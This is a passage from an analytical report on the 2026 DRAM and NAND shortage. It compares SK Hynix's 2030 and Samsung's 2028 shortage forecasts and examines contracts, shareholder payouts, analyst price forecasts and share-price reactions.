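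The percentages therefore can't show which company has sold more of its output in advance, because SK Hynix's figure covers signed contracts for the next two years, while Samsung's is a goal for a later year. In late November, Shaik (2026) reported in *Samsung's memory chip production capacity through 2029 is already booked* that customers had booked most of Samsung's capacity through 2029, though the headline omits "most". That would bring Samsung close to being sold out, as SK Hynix claims to be.

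The reports also disagree about how much customers have paid Samsung in advance. In the July article on the 60% to 70% share, 권 quoted Samsung as saying that it had already received about a quarter of the agreed prepayments. But 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "메모리 공급 부족 2028년까지"…5대 빅테크와 5년 계약[컨콜종합]*, an article from the same day, reports that prepayments cover about 25% of the contracted volume. If a contract worth 100 required a prepayment of 20, Samsung would hold 5 by the first account and 25 by the second. The first account is better evidence because it quotes Samsung directly.

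Samsung would not disclose the amount, citing confidentiality agreements. Its accounts show that total advances from customers rose by 70.4% in the first half of 2026 (Wang, 2026, *Samsung advances jump 70% amid shift to long-term memory deals*), but that total covers the whole company, so it may include payments for other products.

### How a forecast helps to sell a contract

In July, Samsung said many customers were asking for long-term agreements because more of them expected a prolonged shortage. Almost every customer wanted such an agreement, and Samsung did not have the capacity to satisfy them all.

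A buyer who believes SK Hynix's forecast has good reason to accept a minimum price that it would refuse if it expected the shortage to end in 2028. Suppose memory costs 100 during the shortage and 50 afterwards, and a customer signs a contract for 2027 to 2031 under which it pays the market price but never less than 80. If the shortage ends at the end of 2028, the customer pays 30 above the market price in each of the last three years, for a total of 90. If the shortage ends at the end of 2030, it pays the extra 30 only in 2031. Guaranteed supply is also worth more to the customer in a longer shortage.

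The forecasts may influence the newer contract customers more than the cloud companies that signed first. The cloud companies know their own data-centre plans better than any supplier does, and they can compare what several suppliers tell them. A car maker that buys little memory probably has less information for judging a forecast. Neither SK Hynix nor Samsung has published anything that would test whether the forecasts influence the two groups differently.

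### How contracts support the forecast

When a Goldman Sachs analyst asked SK Hynix what its long-term agreements meant, managers cited them to support the claim that the company was sold out through 2029, according to 董. Using the contracts as evidence of scarcity is partly circular, since some customers sign only because they expect scarcity, and producers are among the people telling them to expect it.

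Contracts also make the market feel tighter for customers without one. If producers make 100 units and customers want 115, the average customer gets 87% of what it wants. But if contracts guarantee some customers all 65 units they want, the others want 50 units but must share the remaining 35, so they get only 70%, even though total supply and demand haven't changed. Those customers then have a stronger reason to ask for a contract, and a producer can truthfully report that requests are rising.

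The contracts still have some value as evidence, because a customer that pays a deposit puts money behind its view of the market, which an analyst's forecast or an informal request doesn't require. Larger deposits are stronger evidence, but neither company has disclosed their size.

In the longer run, contracts help end the shortage. Samsung said it negotiated terms to offset the risk of future investment, and that the minimum price for general-purpose memory fully reflected this risk. A producer with a guaranteed price can equip a clean room that it might otherwise leave empty. If producers use an expected shortage to sell more contracts, they can safely add more supply in 2029 and 2030.

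The terms also protect both companies if the shortage ends early, which suggests that neither is certain how long it will last. A producer certain of scarcity through 2030 would gain little from deposits or minimum prices before 2031, and it would give up some of the profit from further price rises by agreeing to a price range. Such protection is ordinary prudence when a fab has to earn money for many years after 2030, so it does not show that either company doubts its forecast.

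SK Hynix plans to keep the contracted share of its capacity close to the present level, while Samsung wants to commit 60% to 70%. These plans fit the two forecasts if SK Hynix is more confident about prices in 2029 and 2030, since it would then have more reason to leave output for the open market. But this is an inference from loosely stated percentages, and SK Hynix's "over 50%" could turn out to be nearly as high as Samsung's target.

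### SK Hynix and its shareholders

SK Hynix sells almost nothing but memory, so the value of its shares depends largely on how long the shortage lasts. For example, a hypothetical company that earns 100 a year during a shortage and 20 a year afterwards would earn 260 over five years if the shortage lasted two years, and 420 if it lasted four.

SK Hynix's managers said on the October call that the share price did not fully reflect the company's earnings and cash flow. Chief executive Kwak Noh-jung closed the call by arguing that long-term agreements were making demand easier to predict and profits more durable. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted business*, read the results similarly, but added "for now". Investors who accept this argument should be willing to pay more for each won of profit, because they would no longer expect profits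 to crash.

SK Hynix also announced that it would return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, about two and a half times the minimum it plans to spend on buildings and equipment that year. According to 권 and 박, the total consists of more than 30 trillion won in cash dividends and more than 60 trillion won in buybacks of shares, which the company will then cancel.

Ganglani attributed much of this money to one-off gains on SK Hynix's stake in Kioxia, the Japanese NAND maker, rather than to the shortage. Half of the third-quarter dividend of 20,000 won a share is a special payment from those gains, and SK Hynix will pay more once it knows the final amount.

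The buybacks give SK Hynix a reason not to want its forecast to push up the share price. If the price rises by 10% before the company buys, 60 trillion won will buy about 9% fewer shares. A company that cared only about buying cheaply would sound gloomy until it had finished. But a higher price immediately benefits shareholders who want to sell, and managers who have just called the shares undervalued clearly want investors to value them more highly.

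### The abandoned Solidigm listing

Five days before the call, SK Hynix dropped a plan to list Solidigm, its American NAND subsidiary, on the US stock market. Many SK Hynix shareholders had disliked the plan. SK Hynix formed Solidigm after buying Intel's flash memory business for $9 billion. *SK hynix halts review of Solidigm's US stock market listing* (Kang, 2026) cites reports that the listing could have come as early as 2027 and valued Solidigm at up to $150 billion.

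The money was meant to fund new production in the United States, since Solidigm's factory is in Dalian, China. SK Hynix could have paid for this itself, but money from outside investors would have left it more to spend on Korean fabs, dividends and buybacks. Its shareholders objected that new Solidigm shares would dilute their stake and give other investors part of the subsidiary's growth. They also complained that SK Hynix already had two listed parent companies above it, according to 박 (2026), in *솔리다임 상장 검토, 22일 밤 멈춰서…SK하이닉스, 투자구상 원점[종합]*.

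Two regulators then said that South Korea's rules on duplicate listings applied to Solidigm. The rules would have required the Korean parent to assess how a listing abroad would affect its shareholders and to protect them, but would not have banned the listing outright. President Lee Jae-myung also spoke about respect for shareholders, which many took as a reference to Solidigm.

Falling chip shares also weakened the financial case for the listing. To raise $15 billion, a company has to sell about a tenth of its shares at a valuation of $150 billion, but about a fifth at half that valuation. On the October call, Kwak cited market volatility and the fall in chip shares, not the shareholders' protests. Ganglani described the listing as postponed, but 박 reported that SK Hynix had stopped its review and had no plan to resume it.

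SK Hynix therefore had a strong reason to reassure investors on 28 October. That may have affected how prominently it presented the 2030 forecast, but it can't explain why the company chose that year. Kwak told Reuters in July, before the dispute over Solidigm began in August, that demand would exceed capacity even after 2030.

The decision to stop the listing is weak evidence of what SK Hynix believes about 2030. An owner that expects years of high profits should be reluctant to sell part of a memory business while chip share prices are low, but protests from shareholders and regulators would probably have stopped the listing anyway.

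### Samsung's phone business

Samsung makes phones, televisions and appliances as well as memory, so the shortage raises profits in its memory business but also raises costs in its other businesses. *메모리가 갈랐다…삼성전자 역대 최대 실적에도 MX 첫 적자* (박 and 권, 2026) reports that Samsung's mobile and network business made an operating loss of 0.7 trillion won in the second quarter of 2026, its first quarterly loss. Sales were good, but the cost of memory and other components had risen faster than Samsung could raise prices.

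Profit fell most on cheap phones. Samsung can protect some of its profit on the expensive Galaxy S models, but competition limits what it can charge for the Galaxy A series. Strong sales of Galaxy A phones therefore raised revenue but reduced profit. An unnamed industry source told 박 and 권 that each sale of some budget models made a loss of more than 10% of the selling price.

Samsung's smartphone business lost another 0.6 trillion won in the third quarter, and televisions and appliances lost 0.2 trillion, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자 DX, 두 분기 연속 적자…스마트폰 6천억원·가전 2천억원 손실*. Some observers had feared a smartphone loss of more than a trillion won, but new folding phones sold well and raised the average price. Finance chief Park Soon-cheol expected cost pressure on the device division to continue in 2027.

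Over the first nine months of 2026, the device division's revenue rose by more than 9 trillion won from a year earlier, while its operating profit fell by about 10 trillion (전, 2026, *매출 9조 늘고 영업익 10조 줄었다...노태문 DX의 9개월*). That fall is small compared with Samsung's memory profit. In the third quarter alone, memory made an estimated profit of about 110 trillion won, more than the whole group's 107.4 trillion, because Samsung's other chip businesses lost money too (고, 2026, *메모리 홀로 110조···삼성전자 107조 영업익의 그림자*). What the phone division pays Samsung's memory division for chips also stays within the group.

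Samsung as a whole therefore gains enormously from the shortage, so its phone losses are unlikely to have made it forecast an earlier end than SK Hynix did. The losses may make its executives more aware of how high prices affect customers, but no reported remark connects the phone business to the 2028 forecast.

Samsung's shareholders also expect large payments. The cash dividend for the third quarter alone is 30 trillion won, according to *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조* (박, 2026), and the company plans to return up to 110 trillion won for the year. Like SK Hynix, it has reason to persuade investors that its high profits will continue.

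### Why the years differ

Selling contracts does not seem to be the main reason the companies chose different years, because Samsung had good reason to name the later one. In October it was still negotiating with ten customers and wanted to commit most of its 2030 capacity. Customers would be more willing to reserve memory for 2030 if Samsung predicted a shortage that year, but it forecast only as far as 2028. Contract length does not explain the difference either, since Samsung's contracts run for five years, as SK Hynix's usually do.

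In July, Samsung announced its first multi-year supply deals on the same day that it forecast a shortage into 2028, Reuters reported in *Samsung Sees Chip Shortage Extending To 2028, Touts Long-Term Supply Deals* (2026). By October, Samsung had twice as many signed customers, and its forecast was still 2028.

The companies' relations with their shareholders are a better explanation for the difference between the forecasts. SK Hynix depends on memory alone, its shares had lost about half their value since the middle of the year, and it had just given up a listing that its investors opposed. But Samsung also earns nearly all of its profit from chips, so its shareholders care how long the shortage lasts too. Shareholder relations can therefore explain why SK Hynix stresses its forecast more, but they only weakly explain why the forecasts are two years apart.

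The two companies' executives may simply differ in how far ahead they are willing to speak, as Samsung's July remark about limited visibility suggests. This explanation doesn't require a hidden motive, and neither company has said anything that rules it out.

### What a long forecast can cost

A producer can also lose by predicting too long a shortage, because other companies may decide to build fabs. A new fab takes so long to build that a rival starting in 2027 cannot expect to sell into a shortage that ends in 2028, but it could hope to catch the end of one that it believes will last through 2030. A 2028 forecast therefore gives rivals less reason to build. There is no evidence that Samsung chose its year for this reason, and CXMT was planning to expand before either company's October call.

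Customers may also learn to manage with less memory. Suppose a processor designer can spend 100 on a redesign that saves 30 a year while memory is scarce. The redesign pays for itself if the shortage lasts four more years, but not if it lasts two. The closest real example is the move from 12-layer to 8-layer HBM, which could outlast the shortage.

Samsung's own phone business is adapting similarly. In 2027 it will focus on its most expensive models and try to persuade buyers of cheaper phones to choose more expensive ones, 박 reported. Samsung expects the low end of the phone market to shrink, so that the industry sells fewer phones for more money.

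High prices can also attract government scrutiny. Samsung and SK Hynix, then called Hynix, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2005 to fixing DRAM prices and paid fines of $300 million and $185 million respectively. Nothing reported about the 2026 forecasts suggests that the companies coordinated them. But because there are only three large DRAM producers, competition authorities have reason to watch what each says publicly about future supply, especially when a producer also promises to install machines only as demand requires.

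The day after Samsung's October call, its chip head, Jun Young-hyun, told employees never to make unreasonable demands on customers or flaunt a superior position just because business was booming, according to 황 (2026), in *삼성전자 57주년⋯DS '호황 경계'·DX 'AI 혁신' 강조 [종합]*. The message did not mention the shortage forecast, but it suggests that Samsung's management saw a risk in pressing its advantage too hard. If so, Samsung might prefer not to tell customers that they face four more years of scarcity.

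### What the companies expected before earlier downturns

Samsung did not foresee how bad 2019 would be. In October 2018, near the top of an earlier boom, it expected earnings to be weak in the first quarter of 2019 for seasonal reasons, then improve as the memory market recovered. Its operating profit fell by more than half, from 58.9 trillion won in 2018 to 27.8 trillion in 2019. SK Hynix's fell from 20.8 trillion won to 2.7 trillion.

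SK Hynix recognised the downturn of 2022 and 2023 sooner than Samsung did, although prices were already falling by then. In October 2022 it announced that it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half. Samsung said that month that it was not considering deliberate production cuts, but it began cutting production in April 2023. SK Hynix and Samsung's chip division both lost heavily that year. SK Hynix lost 1.8 trillion won in July to September 2023 and made a profit of 7 trillion won in the same quarter of 2024, according to Reuters' *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix posts record profit*.

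The companies' earlier outlooks proved wrong within a few quarters, even though their managers saw orders before outsiders did. A forecast for 2030 has to hold for far longer. It may have firmer support than those outlooks had, because customers have now signed multiyear contracts and paid deposits, but those contracts have not yet been through a downturn.

The more recent forecasts were more accurate. In October 2025, SK hynix (2025) announced that it had secured demand for all of its 2026 DRAM and NAND, and Samsung expected demand to exceed its supply. Both were right about 2026 and, if anything, too cautious, since SK hynix's finance chief, Kim Woo-hyun, said a year later that memory demand had grown far more than initially expected.

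Samsung underestimated a fall in 2018 and SK Hynix underestimated a rise in 2025, as one would expect if their managers assumed that the market would stay roughly the same. Two cases are too few to establish a habit, but a forecast of continued scarcity made in a quarter of record profits could contain the same mistake.

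## How analysts, investors and other memory makers read the forecasts

Most outside analysts agreed with SK Hynix and Samsung that DRAM would be very scarce in 2027, but many disagreed with them about 2028. By the end of November 2026, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and the research firms TrendForce and Counterpoint all expected memory prices or memory makers' profits to weaken in 2028. SK Hynix's forecast for 2030 had even less support.

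### Support for a shortage through 2030

C.J. Muse, an analyst at the investment bank Cantor, came closest to endorsing SK Hynix's date. In a comment on 28 October quoted by MarketWatch, Muse said management's outlook for AI spending supported a "structural" imbalance between supply and demand through 2030. Muse may only have been reporting SK Hynix's view. Muse's own arguments were that the AI boom would last longer than past cycles, that profit margins would stay high, and that producers now wait one to two years for chipmaking machines.

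The wait for machines is a good reason to expect little relief in 2027, but a weaker reason to expect the same in 2030. Even with the longer wait, a producer that orders at the end of 2026 would have its machines by the end of 2028. But the wait makes it harder for SK Hynix and Samsung to fill empty clean rooms at short notice, as both plan to do if demand holds up.

Some weeks before the October calls, Adata chairman Chen Li-bai said that DRAM shortages could last another ten years because the industry had underestimated demand from AI, TechSpot reported. That is much longer than SK Hynix forecast. Chen has a financial interest in the shortage, since Adata buys memory chips to sell as modules and drives and gains when the chips it already holds become more expensive.

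### Near balance in 2028

Goldman Sachs published the most detailed of the opposing forecasts on 22 November. It expects DRAM supply to fall 5.1% short of demand in 2027 but only 1.2% short in 2028, which is close to balance (김, *반도체 호시절도 내년까지"…삼전닉스 목표가 잇따라 낮춘 IB들*, 2026). Goldman's analysts, including Giuni Lee (钛媒体, *高盛下调三星电子、SK海力士目标价，维持买入评级*, 2026), gave two main reasons. China's CXMT is expanding, and they expect phone and PC makers to need less DRAM.

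*强劲的2027、审慎的2028* (张, 2026) reports that Goldman assumed CXMT's output would grow by 36% in 2027 and 32% in 2028. If CXMT makes 9% of the world's DRAM bits in 2026 and all other producers grow by 22% a year, its faster growth in 2028 adds about 0.8% to world supply. That explains about a fifth of the improvement from 5.1% to 1.2% in Goldman's forecast. The rest has to come from weaker demand or from other producers.

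Goldman thinks 2027 could be the tightest year for DRAM in fifteen years, even though a shortfall of 5.1% is small next to the one described by Micron's Japanese head, who said customers get about half of what they request. Goldman is probably estimating how much memory customers would really use, which is far less than they ask for. On that measure, 2028 is still a year of slight shortage. Goldman's numbers therefore don't strictly contradict Samsung's statement that supply will be tight, but they suggest that most customers would hardly notice the shortage that year.

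Morgan Stanley's Shawn Kim had reached a similar view on 9 November. Kim warned that new fabs would start up from the end of 2027 and that the extra supply could reduce memory makers' profits from 2028. No Morgan Stanley estimate of the gap between supply and demand was reported.

On 22 October, six days before SK Hynix's call, Counterpoint's Kang Kyung-soo said he expected DRAM and NAND prices to fall by 20% to 30% in 2028. Large technology companies used to spend less than half of the cash from their operations on buildings and equipment. They now spend more than 80%, and Microsoft spends 96%, according to 황 (2026), in *[아이포럼 2026]"2028년 메모리 공급 늘지만 빅테크 구매 여력 줄어*. Kang therefore thought this spending would grow more slowly in 2027 and might hardly grow in 2028, when new fabs at SK Hynix, Micron, Samsung and CXMT would raise supply.

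Kang did not expect a glut. Producers now reserve much of their memory for servers, and Kang thought they would send some of it back to phone and car makers as prices returned to normal. Lower prices would also help hyperscalers. If they spend as much on memory in 2028 as in 2027 and prices fall 20% to 30%, they can buy 25% to 43% more of it.

Sigmaintell, a consultancy in Beijing, forecast in September that the gap between supply and demand would narrow significantly in 2027 as DRAM capacity grew and demand shifted (Chiang, 2026, *Sigmaintell*). Samsung expects the gap to widen that year. Sigmaintell also thought the memory market would keep growing through 2028 and might shrink in 2029.

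### Prices that peak before the shortage ends

TrendForce expects DRAM price increases to slow, and possibly stop, in 2027 while supply is still tight. Its forecasts became more cautious over four months. In July, TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) predicted that DRAM supply would be constrained in 2027 and NAND supply would ease. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports the firm's later forecast, given at an event in Seoul on 18 November. It expected general-purpose DRAM prices to rise by 10% to 15% in the last quarter of 2026, 5% to 10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3% to 8% in the second, and 0% to 5% in each of the last two. Together, the 2027 increases would raise prices by 8% to 31% over the year.

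A week later TrendForce lowered its revenue forecasts for 2027. It still expected the DRAM shortage to last all year, but said that contract prices might be flat in the second half, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*. On 27 November it published two scenarios for conventional DRAM, which 會原 (2026), in *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？*, described in detail:

- In the base case, prices level off in the second half of 2027 and fall for all products from the first quarter of 2028. This assumes that server shipments slow in 2028, as TrendForce currently predicts, while DRAM output keeps growing strongly.
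- In the bear case, server makers cut their purchases and companies along the supply chain use up their stocks. Server shipments slow in 2027, and prices start to fall in the last quarter of that year.

TrendForce noticed that companies were reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028 and buying DRAM slightly less eagerly. They were worried that the US midterm elections would slow data-centre construction, and that Nvidia might change how it helps finance neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. New US export rules could also reduce demand in Asia. It was still unclear how much any of this would affect demand, according to 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026).

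Prices can level off during a shortage because buyers reach their budget limits before they run out of uses for memory. Han (2026) reported in late October, in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, that price growth had slowed sharply even though the shortage was getting worse. Industry sources told Han that supply from the leading producers would shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. They were probably describing the supply left for buyers without long-term contracts. They cannot have meant total output, because SK Hynix and Samsung both forecast double-digit growth in DRAM shipments for the last quarter of 2026.

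The forecasts for 2028 differ much more in the size of the price fall than in its direction.

| Firm | Date in 2026 | DRAM prices in 2028 | NAND prices in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | July | SK Hynix's average down more than 50% | SK Hynix's down about 69% over the year |
| Counterpoint | 22 October | Down 20% to 30% | Down 20% to 30% |
| Goldman Sachs | 22 November | Conventional DRAM down 19% | Down 21% |
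| TrendForce, base case | 27 November | Conventional DRAM falling from the first quarter | Not reported; falling during 2027 |

Prices would stay above 2025 levels under all of these forecasts. Goldman expects conventional DRAM prices to rise by 32% in 2027 and then fall by 19%, which would leave the average price in 2028 about 7% higher than in 2026. Bernstein, an investment research firm, predicted a much larger fall, but even then SK Hynix's DRAM would cost nearly twice as much as in 2025 and earn a gross margin of 86.4%, PC Gamer reported. Phone makers could therefore face expensive memory in 2028 even if prices fall as these analysts expect.

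### NAND as an early test

SK Hynix's forecast covers the whole memory market, and its first test will be in NAND. TrendForce expects NAND supply to exceed demand in 2027. It forecasts that contract prices will fall by up to 5% in the first quarter, and that prices for every type of NAND will be falling from the second quarter.

In the last months of 2026, Chinese cloud companies cut their orders of solid-state drives for 2027, according to *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026). They could not get enough GPUs, already had large inventories, and were slow to earn money from AI. North American companies ordered more drives, but not enough to offset the cuts. TrendForce expects NAND output to grow by 25% to 30% in 2027. Some Chinese companies also cut orders for server DRAM that their long-term contracts did not cover, and North American buyers quickly took all of it.

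If TrendForce is right, the shortage will end in 2027 for one half of the memory market, three years earlier than SK Hynix forecast. SK Hynix could still be right about DRAM, but its forecast for "memory" in general would be wrong.

Spot prices, which buyers pay for immediate delivery, had begun to slip for both DRAM and NAND. At the end of November a common DDR5 chip cost $60.33, 0.7% less than at the previous trade, and the price of a standard NAND wafer fell 3.2% in the same week. These falls are small, and the spot market mostly serves smaller buyers and consumer products. Buyers of consumer DRAM were using up their stocks instead of ordering more, so spot prices are a poor guide to demand from data centres.

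### Comparisons between 2028 and 2030

Journalists and analysts rarely treated the different years in the two companies' forecasts as a disagreement. *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* (Wang, 2026), published the day after Samsung's call, presented the two outlooks as one message about strong demand and slow construction. In late November, 권 described SK Hynix's orders through 2029 and then Samsung's forecast for 2028, without discussing why the years differed. Goldman expected conventional DRAM prices to fall by almost the same amount at both companies in 2028, 20% at Samsung and 19% at SK Hynix. None of these reports includes an analyst's explanation of the two-year gap.

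The sharper contrast was between the producers and outside forecasters. Morales (2026), in *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*, contrasted TrendForce's price forecast with the producers' statements. TrendForce expects the shortage to start easing in 2028. "Years earlier" therefore fits SK Hynix, which said in its English results release that the shortage would "persist through 2030", according to TechRadar's *'Supply shortage to persist through 2030'. Memory crisis could last until 2030*. It fits Samsung less well, because 2028 is the last year Samsung spoke about.

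Samsung cited market research firms for its view of 2028, but Counterpoint's Kang had predicted falling prices for that year only a week earlier. Either Samsung relied mainly on other firms, or it thinks supply can be tight while prices fall. TrendForce changed its outlook after Samsung's call, so a December summary of research firms' opinions would probably sound less confident about 2028 than Samsung did in October.

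### Share prices in October and November

SK Hynix's shares rose 10.9% on 28 October, the day it published its results. Samsung's shares rose 9% before it reported its own results, according to Ganglani, and South Korea's main share index, the KOSPI, rose 6.6%.

Much of this had little to do with the 2030 forecast. Technology shares across Asia had been rising since the day before, when the AI company Anthropic filed to go public. SK Hynix also beat analysts' estimates, with revenue 7% higher than expected and an operating margin of 80% rather than 78.4%, and it announced a large payout to shareholders. Chief executive Kwak Noh-jung had already given the 2030 date in July, when SK Hynix's shares began trading on the American Nasdaq exchange, according to Roach (2026), in *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*.

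The Irish Times reported that Samsung's shares fell on 29 October, after its record results, as investors questioned whether the technology boom would last. The shares had just gained 9% on a rival's good news, and some investors may have sold at the higher price, so the fall doesn't show that they were punishing Samsung for naming an earlier year than SK Hynix.

Even after its jump, SK Hynix was worth just over 50% less than at its mid-year peak. The gains of 28 October did not last. On 23 November SK Hynix closed at 1,085,000 won, its lowest since mid-April, and Samsung closed at 177,500 won, its lowest since the end of March.

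### What investors doubted

Investors worried mainly about weaker demand and excess supply. AI companies might spend less, because data centres were taking too long to build and might not earn enough, and memory makers might build too much, as they had in earlier booms. The worry about excess supply had already stalled a rally in memory shares by July, when Wang (2026) reported in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* that investors were reconsidering whether the DRAM market could end up oversupplied. The October forecasts did not remove that worry.

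Goldman concluded that investors had already priced in no growth in cloud companies' capital spending in 2028, and memory prices 40% below the bank's own earlier forecast. It therefore still recommended both shares after cutting its target prices by 30% for Samsung, to 350,000 won, and by 43% for SK Hynix, to 2 million won. The reduced targets were nearly double the closing prices of 23 November.

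Goldman also estimated that conventional DRAM prices over the next two years would have to be 32% to 54% below its forecast before customers had a strong financial reason to break their long-term contracts. In a downturn as severe as recent ones, it estimated that Samsung's 2028 operating profit would be 54% below the main forecast, but its operating margin would still be 35%. Goldman named delayed data centres and software that uses less memory as the main risks to its outlook.

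### Why a share price says little about the end year

At the end of October, SK Hynix's shares traded at only 3.1 times the profit analysts expected for 2027, MarketWatch reported. A multiple that low means investors did not expect profits to stay at that level for long. It can't be used to work out which year they expected the shortage to end, because the share price also depends on how far profits might fall afterwards and how likely investors think each outcome is.

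Suppose a share is worth 500 if the shortage lasts through 2030 and 200 if it ends in 2028. If the share trades at 310, investors see a 37% chance of the longer shortage. But if the share would be worth only 420 in the longer shortage, because memory prices would be lower, the same 310 implies a 50% chance. An outsider can see only the share price, and has to guess both the probability investors assign to the longer shortage and the value they put on the share in each case.

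Other news moves the shares too. In November, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, investors did not know whether the company would change how it buys HBM. 张 reported that Huang's return removed part of that uncertainty. A fall in SK Hynix's shares during those weeks could have reflected worries about Nvidia's purchasing, even if investors had not changed their view of how long the shortage would last.

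### Micron, CXMT and other suppliers

In November, Micron's managers supported Samsung's outlook for 2028, saying that supply would be tighter in both 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. Their forecast is stronger than Samsung's because it compares 2028 with a year everyone has experienced, though it still allows for 2028 to be easier than 2027. Chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra said that Micron had sold 75% of its 2027 capacity and was arranging supply for 2028 with customers, who wanted more over the next five years than it could promise.

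CXMT told investors in the same month that supply was still short, 第一财经 reported. Its president, Cao Kanyu, said demand for memory to run AI on devices such as phones was growing much faster than demand elsewhere. Goldman expects phones and PCs to need less DRAM, but both claims could be true if people buy fewer devices and AI models need more memory in each. CXMT's shareholders had been nervous too, and by 30 October the company had lost more than 880 billion yuan of market value in about a month.

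| Date in 2026 | Company | Product | Reported wording | Furthest year covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By September | Adata | DRAM | Shortages could last another ten years | About 2036 |
| 28 October | SK Hynix | Memory | Shortage "to persist through 2030" | 2030 |
| 29 October | Samsung | Memory | Tight supply to continue in 2028 too | 2028 |
| 17 November | CXMT | Memory (it makes DRAM) | Supply shortage continues | None |
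| 21 November | Micron | Memory | 2027 and 2028 tighter than 2026 | 2028 |

SK Hynix and Adata come closest to giving an end year. Micron and Samsung say only that supply will stay tight into 2028, and CXMT described the present market. All five companies sell memory, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be.

Some producers' behaviour already differs between the DRAM and NAND markets. TrendForce noted that YMTC, which shipped 14% of the world's NAND in the second quarter, had begun to be more flexible in price talks. A producer has little reason to do that while customers are competing for its chips. In consumer DRAM, the Taiwanese companies Nanya and Winbond were filling part of the gap that larger producers left when they moved to server memory.

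### Samsung's remarks in Singapore

Kim Yong-kwan, who heads strategy for Samsung's chip division, addressed one of the market's worries at a Morgan Stanley conference in Singapore on 18 November. He said that neoclouds made up about 8% of the whole market and that financial trouble at some of them was unlikely to threaten the growth of AI. Nine days later, TrendForce included cuts by neoclouds in its bear case.

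The neoclouds' 8% share is small compared with the demand Samsung described for 2027, but it is larger than the shortage Goldman expects in 2027 or 2028. If Kim meant 8% of memory demand, neoclouds halving their orders would cut total demand by 4%. In Goldman's forecast, that would leave a small shortage in 2027 and a surplus in 2028.
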